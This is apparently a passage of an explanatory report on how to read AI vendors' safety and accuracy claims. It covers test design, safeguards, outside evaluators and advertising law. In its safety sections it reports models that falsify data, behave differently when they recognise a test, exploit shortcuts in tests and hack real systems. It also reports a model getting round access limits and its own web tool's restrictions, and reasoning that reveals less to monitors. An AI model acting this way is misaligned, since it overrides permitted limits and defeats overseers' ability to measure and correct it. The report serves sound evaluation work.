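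An outside measure gives a very different number. TNW reports that the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 204 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 196, its hallucination rate is 204/400, or 51%, although only about 20% of its responses are false. Both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis found an improvement over Sol, but neither figure is the chance that a given answer from Astra is wrong.

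### Which safeguards were on

OpenAI ran the honeypot test without its production safeguards, so Sol's 48% describes the bare model, not the product customers had been using. Testing the bare model is reasonable because it shows what would happen if the other protections failed, but it can exaggerate the difference a customer will notice.

The launch page and the system card both include tests of computer and browser work, with and without extra protection. In these tests, vague instructions and confusing permissions make it easy for the agent to do something harmful, such as buying the wrong item or sending private data to a stranger. Auto-review is the automated reviewer described above. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when the agent must ask the user for approval.

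| Test and safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch page, no extra protection | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| Launch page, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| System card, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| System card, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

Astra is better in every row, but the safeguards help Sol much more. With the default protections, a customer should expect Astra to make roughly two-fifths as many of these mistakes as Sol, while the first row suggests about a ninth as many. Both rates will be lower in ordinary work, because OpenAI selected tasks that invite mistakes.

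### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers look for signs of such recognition in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found these signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI.

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that such low rates aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

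A model is more likely to pass a safety test if it can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model oversteps on 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it recognises half the tests and always behaves well in those, its measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the chance of a clean result rises to 22%. Only the 150 unrecognised trials effectively count, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%.

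Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra's rate is about 630 per million tasks, with a 95% range of roughly 430 to 880. The gap between the models is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

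Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than the 0% on the launch page because it comes from many trials on realistic tasks and the failure rate is above zero.

The simulation also has a weakness, because the monitor judged misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. The same limitation affects the counts of recognized tests, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

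Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get.

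The mistaken instructions don't fully explain what happened. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the exercises did not test those conditions.

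The search for these incidents also shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in a batch that the first search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. Anthropic didn't advertise either rate, but a vendor that wanted a reassuring number could honestly publish the second.

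### Accuracy claims that outsiders tested

The best-known example of an accuracy claim failing an outside test comes from legal research tools. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI product. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products on more than 200 legal questions. They fixed the questions in advance and included some with false premises. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

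Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The specialist tools did better, but 17% of 200 questions is about 34 hallucinated answers, far too many to attribute to chance.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that each linked citation leads to a real document. A tool can link to a real document and still describe it wrongly, which is the error more likely to hurt a lawyer who doesn't click the link. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown about 90% accuracy on the kinds of question its customers ask, and that the study included kinds they rarely ask. This is a fair objection to using 33% as an everyday error rate, but outsiders couldn't check Thomson Reuters' own figure.

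Later results for other products are better. In October 2025, Vals AI tested three newer legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw was in that test, so it doesn't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved.

Small errors in voting information can also do harm, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on common election questions, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that majorities of the testers rated about half the answers inaccurate. One model answered that Californians could vote by text message. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used the developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the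 public chatbots.

The same issue came up before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

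Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, which weakens this defence. Even if Anthropic is right, the result matters to anyone who builds a voter-information service on the developer interface. The web results are more relevant to someone using Claude's own app.

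The reliability of the ranking depends on the sample size. If each chatbot gave 100 answers, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT would be about four combined standard errors, and the gap between Claude and Copilot only 1.3. A reporter could then safely write that Claude did worse than ChatGPT, but not that it did worse than Copilot.

Answers can also change from one day to the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a project that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The charity's staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions on topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.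 Repeating a question reveals inconsistency that a single test would miss, though 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. A chatbot that is good at rejecting known falsehoods may still give the wrong polling hours, so a vendor that calls its chatbot "accurate on elections" should specify the task.

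### What happened on real websites

Vendors also learn about failures by watching their models at work, where they can find kinds of failure that no test was looking for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups what it found under four headings:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
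- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

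Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

These cases don't give a failure rate, because a list of incidents doesn't include the number of trials. They also come from Anthropic's own tests and staff, so customers' experience may differ. They don't show that Claude is less safe than rival models, since a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have a longer list.

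They are most useful as a source of test cases. A honeypot test like OpenAI's counts attacks on a planted service, so a model that wrongly submitted a sensitive form would still get a perfect score. A firm that wants an agent to fill in web forms should therefore include some forms the agent should leave alone, and run the tests on a copy of the website.

### What a usable safety claim must state

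A buyer should look for four facts beside any safety or accuracy figure, and ask the vendor for any that are missing.

1. The event counted. "Unsafe behavior" is too vague. "Sent a payment without the user's approval" is clear enough for someone else to count. The vendor should also say whether attempts count or only successes.
2. The number of trials. The vendor should give the number of failures, the number of runs and the number of different tasks. It should also say how it chose the tasks and how often the model appeared to recognise a test.
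3. The safeguards switched on. The claim should name the model version, the effort setting, the interface and any reviewer, filter or confirmation policy. If filters passed some requests to another model, the claim should give that share.
4. Who ran the test. The vendor should say who wrote the tasks, who graded the results and whether an outsider can repeat the work.

OpenAI's honeypot claim meets the first requirement and most of the third and fourth, but it doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 300, a complete version would read: "In 300 runs by OpenAI on hard hacking problems, with production safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra never attacked either of two planted services outside its target. Under these conditions, the true rate of such attacks is probably below 1%, if the runs are independent." This is less impressive than "0%", but a buyer could use it to decide how closely to supervise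 the model.

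## What outside evaluators can check, and on what terms

Most buyers can't run 3,000 safety trials or write hundreds of expert mathematics problems, so they rely on outside evaluators. An evaluator needs access to the model, money to run it and freedom to publish the results, and the developer often controls at least one of these.

### Who tests models, and who pays

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. Epoch AI, Vals AI and academic groups can pay for the same interface as other customers and publish what they find. Their main constraint is cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests in its index.

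Testing before release requires the developer's help. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 in advance with Anthropic's cooperation and published its ranking on launch day. Evaluators without early access publish later, so a developer can influence whose figures reporters see first by choosing who gets early access.

Safety testers often need deeper access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given METR, Apollo Research and other assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The US government's testing institute, now called CAISI, examined o3's abilities in hacking and biology, and UK AISI also had early access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some assessors get versions with fewer safeguards, and some can read the model's private reasoning to check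 whether it is hiding its abilities.

OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some decline. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that accepts donations from AI companies, names its donors and promises that they have no influence over its tests. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are businesses, so a reader should check whether a vendor they rank is also their customer.

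Philanthropy funds many of the nonprofit evaluators, but Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that funding unpredictable and insufficient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement whose donors support work on AI risk, and argues that people move too freely between the evaluators and the AI industry.

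### What an evaluation agreement settles

Each term of an agreement prevents one kind of error and can let in another.

| Term | Error it prevents | Error it can let in |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Buyers see only the vendor's figures at launch | The version on sale differs from the one tested |
| Test after release | The score describes a version nobody can buy | Early customers rely on unchecked figures |
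| Public questions | Faulty questions go unnoticed | Models train on the answers |
| Private questions | Contamination | Readers can't inspect the questions |
| Safeguards off | A refusal looks like inability | The score overstates what customers get |
| Safeguards on | The score overstates what customers get | Testers miss what the model could do if a safeguard failed |
| Evaluator publishes freely | The developer buries a bad result | The report reveals secrets or contains avoidable mistakes |
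| Developer reviews the report first | Leaks and factual mistakes | The developer delays or blocks a bad result |

Vendors and evaluators can combine several of these choices. OpenAI lets some biology and cybersecurity testers use a model both with and without safeguards, which shows what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards stop. An evaluator can also test a model before launch and repeat a sample of the tests on the public version. That would have helped reveal that the public version of o3 scored far below the one OpenAI had demonstrated.

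Time and computing budgets also limit what evaluators can measure. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's ability.

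Limits on publishing are the terms most likely to distort what the public sees. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has released, testers may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. The contract's terms and anything an unreleased model writes are confidential. Another excerpt makes an exception for results from generally available versions. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular.

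A veto can bias the published results even if every report is honest. Suppose many evaluators test the same model with a standard error of five points, and the developer approves only the reports that score it above its true level. The approved scores will average 0.8 standard errors, or four points, too high. OpenAI has published unwelcome findings, including UK AISI's on Astra's simulated attacks, which suggests that it doesn't use its veto this way. But readers can't tell how many reports, if any, it has blocked.

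### ARC Prize and the retained prompts

ARC Prize has two sets of unpublished puzzles. It uses the more secret one for a competition and the other, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models. The semi-private puzzles have to pass through the developer's servers, so ARC Prize requires every developer to agree not to retain them.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also held back some of their prompts.

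ARC Prize was right to decline to test Anthropic's new model. Storing a prompt is different from training on it, and Anthropic's rule applied to every customer, but ARC Prize would have had no way to check what happened to the puzzles, and it can't make a leaked puzzle secret again. Exposing the set could also have spoiled comparisons for later models, while declining meant that readers went without one model's scores. The decision did leave buyers without an outside result on a well-known test just when the model was attracting the most interest.

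The gap was temporary. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. It also lists later Anthropic models, including Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't show how long the delay lasted, because it gives the Fable 5 scores the launch date, when ARC Prize was still refusing to test.

Zero retention doesn't fully protect the puzzles, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores, which can be a sign of exposure.

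ARC Prize doesn't always follow its published policy. The policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all its ARC-AGI-3 runs of Astra cost well over that. The extra spending gave readers much more information about Astra, but a smaller vendor might reasonably ask who qualifies for an exception.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. According to Epoch AI, it asked for permission before the announcement but received it only ahead of OpenAI's o3 demonstration that December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

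Those details became widely known in January 2025. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reports that an Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said the o3 presentation was designed to make OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was.

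In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online discussion that followed the complaint, Epoch replied that the contract had limited what it could disclose. Epoch was more self-critical in a later statement. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI. But it had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it doesn't explain why many contributors knew nothing about the sponsorship.

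A verbal promise not to train on the problems is weak protection, because outsiders can't check it and the developer could still use the problems to tune its harness or choose between versions of a model. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but a written contract could have prohibited both.

Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start, including for harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. It also held back the solutions to 50 problems, though OpenAI still receives the questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch can check whether access helped by comparing a model's scores on those 50 problems and the other 250. For a model that solves half of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about eight points, so the check can reliably detect only an advantage of more than about 15 points.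 When Epoch made this comparison in 2026, it found no sign that access had helped.

Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, which is the most valuable right in the agreement. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so other evaluators can't check Epoch's grading unless OpenAI agrees.

### Norms for evaluators, and whether they follow them

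The *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025, the Forum published a standard called AEF-1. The standard bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and complete a checklist.

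In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks companies to give these evaluators the same access as senior staff doing similar work, protect them from retaliation, and allow them full editorial control. Under the proposed terms, companies could redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. The signatories include the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis.

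The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 would not meet these conditions, because they require OpenAI's approval to publish and make the contract confidential. OpenAI may have changed its terms since. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to a group of evaluation projects, had to use other public signs to judge independence because contract terms were undisclosed.

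The letter names METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. The best evidence on how the standard works in practice comes from a critic, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out past jobs and pending offers. Bak-Coleman gives these examples:

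- While METR was assessing Anthropic in 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. METR answered "No" to the checklist question.
- A person who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A co-author of a Transluce report on models including GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card.
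- OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule Goodfire out.

None of these cases shows that an evaluator changed a result. In the first, Bak-Coleman got the information from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required. The examples suggest that evaluators complete the checklist accurately but that it requires too little disclosure. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and ARC Prize's policy covers both previous and pending employment. Many people who know how to test advanced models learned it at AI companies, so banning former employees could leave too few testers, but disclosing recent jobs would take very little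 effort.

### Does outside testing restrain vendors?

Outside evaluators can check developers' scores for released models. Epoch's re-runs of a science benchmark broadly matched the developers' own scores, and developers know that anyone with an account can repeat such a test. One person with a private test can also check whether a headline gain carries over to other tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness.

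Outside checks can also change an estimate substantially. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI cites this case in its guidance on good evaluation.

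Vendors also correct evaluators. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 settings, the benchmark's co-creator François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The evidence is weaker for tests that need special access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That is a fair description of most pre-release safety testing, but it is too broad overall, since outsiders have tested legal tools and election answers without any company's help. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* listed companies' willingness to grant access as one of the factors that would determine how much auditing METR did. The *FMF Technical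 Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate".

An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it. This influence is very hard to measure, because it could show up only as a milder summary or a test that nobody proposed. More access wouldn't remove the incentive, and could strengthen it by giving the evaluator more to lose.

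The most promising remedies would keep companies from directly funding the evaluators who test their models. Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into, and the Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside bodies run every benchmark in a launch announcement, with no company representatives on their boards and no dependence on a single funder. A common fund would still need a rule about access to models, since funding alone doesn't guarantee it. Access will matter more if governments require audits, which California and dozens of countries want to do, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

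### Weighing an outside result

Suppose a buyer considering Fable 5.2 in December 2026 finds that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access, which is a reason for mild caution. But Artificial Analysis also reported that Fable 5's safety filters had sent 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which is unflattering to Anthropic.

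The exam has more than 2,000 questions, so the standard error is about one point. Fable 5's lead of more than seven points over Opus 4.8 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test conditions match the product much less closely. Artificial Analysis used maximum effort and turned fallback on, so a customer who uses a lower effort setting or turns fallback off needs a different figure. If Opus 4.8 got all of its 9% of the questions right, Fable 5 answered 44 of every 91 questions correctly, or 48%. If Opus 4.8 got them all wrong, Fable 5 answered 53 of every 91 correctly, or 58%.

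The score is from June, and Fable has had two new versions since, so the buyer should look for a result on Fable 5.2 and use the June score only as background.

For an ordinary benchmark score on a model already on sale, it usually matters more that the test was recent and used the version and settings the buyer will use than that it was independent. A vendor's own recent score at the right effort setting is often more useful than an independent score for an older version. Independence matters much more for a safety claim based on private tests, because nobody else can repeat the work. Before relying on such a report, it is worth asking the evaluator who could have stopped its publication and whether anyone on the team has recently worked for the developer or is discussing a job there.

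## What disclosure rules and advertising law require of vendors

No law required OpenAI to write the 17 footnotes under its Astra table, and a rival could publish similar scores without any. A rule could require every vendor to publish such footnotes. Its drafters would have to decide which facts vendors must publish, which claims the rule covers, and what happens to a vendor that breaks it.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

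Four voluntary schemes already list facts that a vendor or a benchmark's owner should report.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | Any model | Version and other details, intended use, groups and conditions that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, caveats |
| STREAM (2025) | Tests of chemical and biological risk | Relevance to the threat, how the test works and who grades it, model version and safeguards, effort to draw out the model's abilities, number of runs and margin of error, human or other baselines, interpretation |
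| Foundation Model Transparency Index (since 2023) | A company's overall openness | 100 indicators about how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people get and use it |
| Audit trail (2026) | Coding scores, including internal ones | How people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, requirements that the tests assume without stating, steps against leakage, remaining uncertainty, a second score on any cleaner part |

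Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards of a page or two. Today's system cards can run to hundreds of pages and still omit a basic fact, such as the item count missing from Astra's card.

STREAM, by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is the most exact of the four. It covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but most of its fields would work equally well for reporting a coding score. For example, its fields include the version the tester used and how that version relates to the one on sale.

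The Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on how much they disclose. The average grade fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the criteria also changed. A company can earn a high grade by publishing a lot, even if one of its headline scores is misleading.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to be accompanied by its audit trail. His best argument is that current disclosures often omit the most useful number. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. OpenAI didn't state how many points memorisation might have added to the score, which a second score on cleaner tasks would have shown. When it audited the two SWE-bench tests, OpenAI also reported how many tasks were broken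 but not its verdict on each one, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but it didn't describe the test's contents. The 4.6-point lead would be about one combined standard error if the test had 200 tasks, and could easily be luck, but it would be more than three standard errors if the test had 2,000.

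Nearly all the proposal's fields describe the benchmark, so a vendor could supply a complete audit trail without disclosing that it ran the model at maximum effort or that another model answered some of the questions.

### Laws written for severe risks

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This includes the maximum size of inputs, such as the length of the context window. A vendor can meet that requirement with the advertised figure, without disclosing the effective context length. Regulators can ask for fuller documentation, but ordinary users have no right to see it.

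The Act adds stricter duties for the most powerful models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Developers who follow its safety chapter must run rigorous, reproducible tests, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators. But the chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, so a developer could follow all of it and still advertise only the highest coding score from several runs.

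California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the ban would almost never cover an inflated benchmark score.

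New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It doesn't cover ordinary performance claims either.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

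1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the whole arrangement.

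Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, under deadlines the companies set, each must form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

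The auditors will check safety controls, not coding or accuracy scores. Next year, a salesperson may truthfully say that a company has an outside auditor. Buyers can then ask what the auditor examined and whether the audit is finished.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord. It may still be enforceable indirectly. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break such promises under the same law that covers false advertising.

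### Workado and the 98% detector

Advertising law bans deceptive practices in commerce. It is much broader than the AI statutes because it applies to claims about any product. It also requires a vendor to have evidence for a performance claim before making it.

The FTC's case against Workado, a small Arizona company, shows how advertising law applies to an accuracy figure. Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text. From late 2022 until June 2024, it advertised an accuracy of 98%, sometimes 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. It also said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. For part of that time, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

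According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the figure came from a test by Norwegian students who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on several kinds of text. Workado used the result for academic text, although it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

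The FTC itself confused the last two numbers. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, but in the complaint that figure covers only text that AI wrote. If both numbers come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model must have recognised human text about 96% of the time, since (53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human writing, while a coin toss, the comparison in the complaint, would flag half. The tool was still far less accurate than advertised, but most of its errors were failures to detect AI text.

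The case ended in a settlement, in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The final order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, requires no payment. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, and it made the company email its subscribers about the settlement. Workado must also keep records about any test it relies on, including:

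- the test data, and why the company chose its methods and measures
- how it kept training data out of the test
- why the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong answers for each kind of text

The records on this list would expose both contamination and a mismatch between the test and the customer's work. But Workado has to keep them for the FTC, and customers don't get to see them.

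The FTC had apparently considered requiring more disclosure. Its notice about the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no section imposing this duty, though one of its clauses still refers to that section by name. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its tool's accuracy. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the problem.

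Enforcement can also be slow. The final order in this case came 33 months after the advertisements began and 14 months after they stopped. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months of 2026, so an order that took as long would concern a model that few people still used.

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 rate

Workado applied a clear measure to the wrong kind of text, but in the Texas case against Pieces Technologies, the measure itself was unclear. Pieces makes software that summarises patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

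By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 outputs without a severe hallucination to support that figure. Pieces had enough outputs, having generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking them would be harder. If a clinician takes five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Software could check them faster, but then the measured rate would depend on how many errors the software missed. The rate also depends on how the company defines it. It will be far lower per sentence than per summary, and "severe" can exclude mistakes that a doctor would want to know about.

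According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the Texas attorney general called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The two sides settled in September 2024, so the case doesn't establish the true rate.

Under the settlement, Pieces must define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it calculated the result. It can instead hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks. The terms last five years, though Texas can lift them after one.

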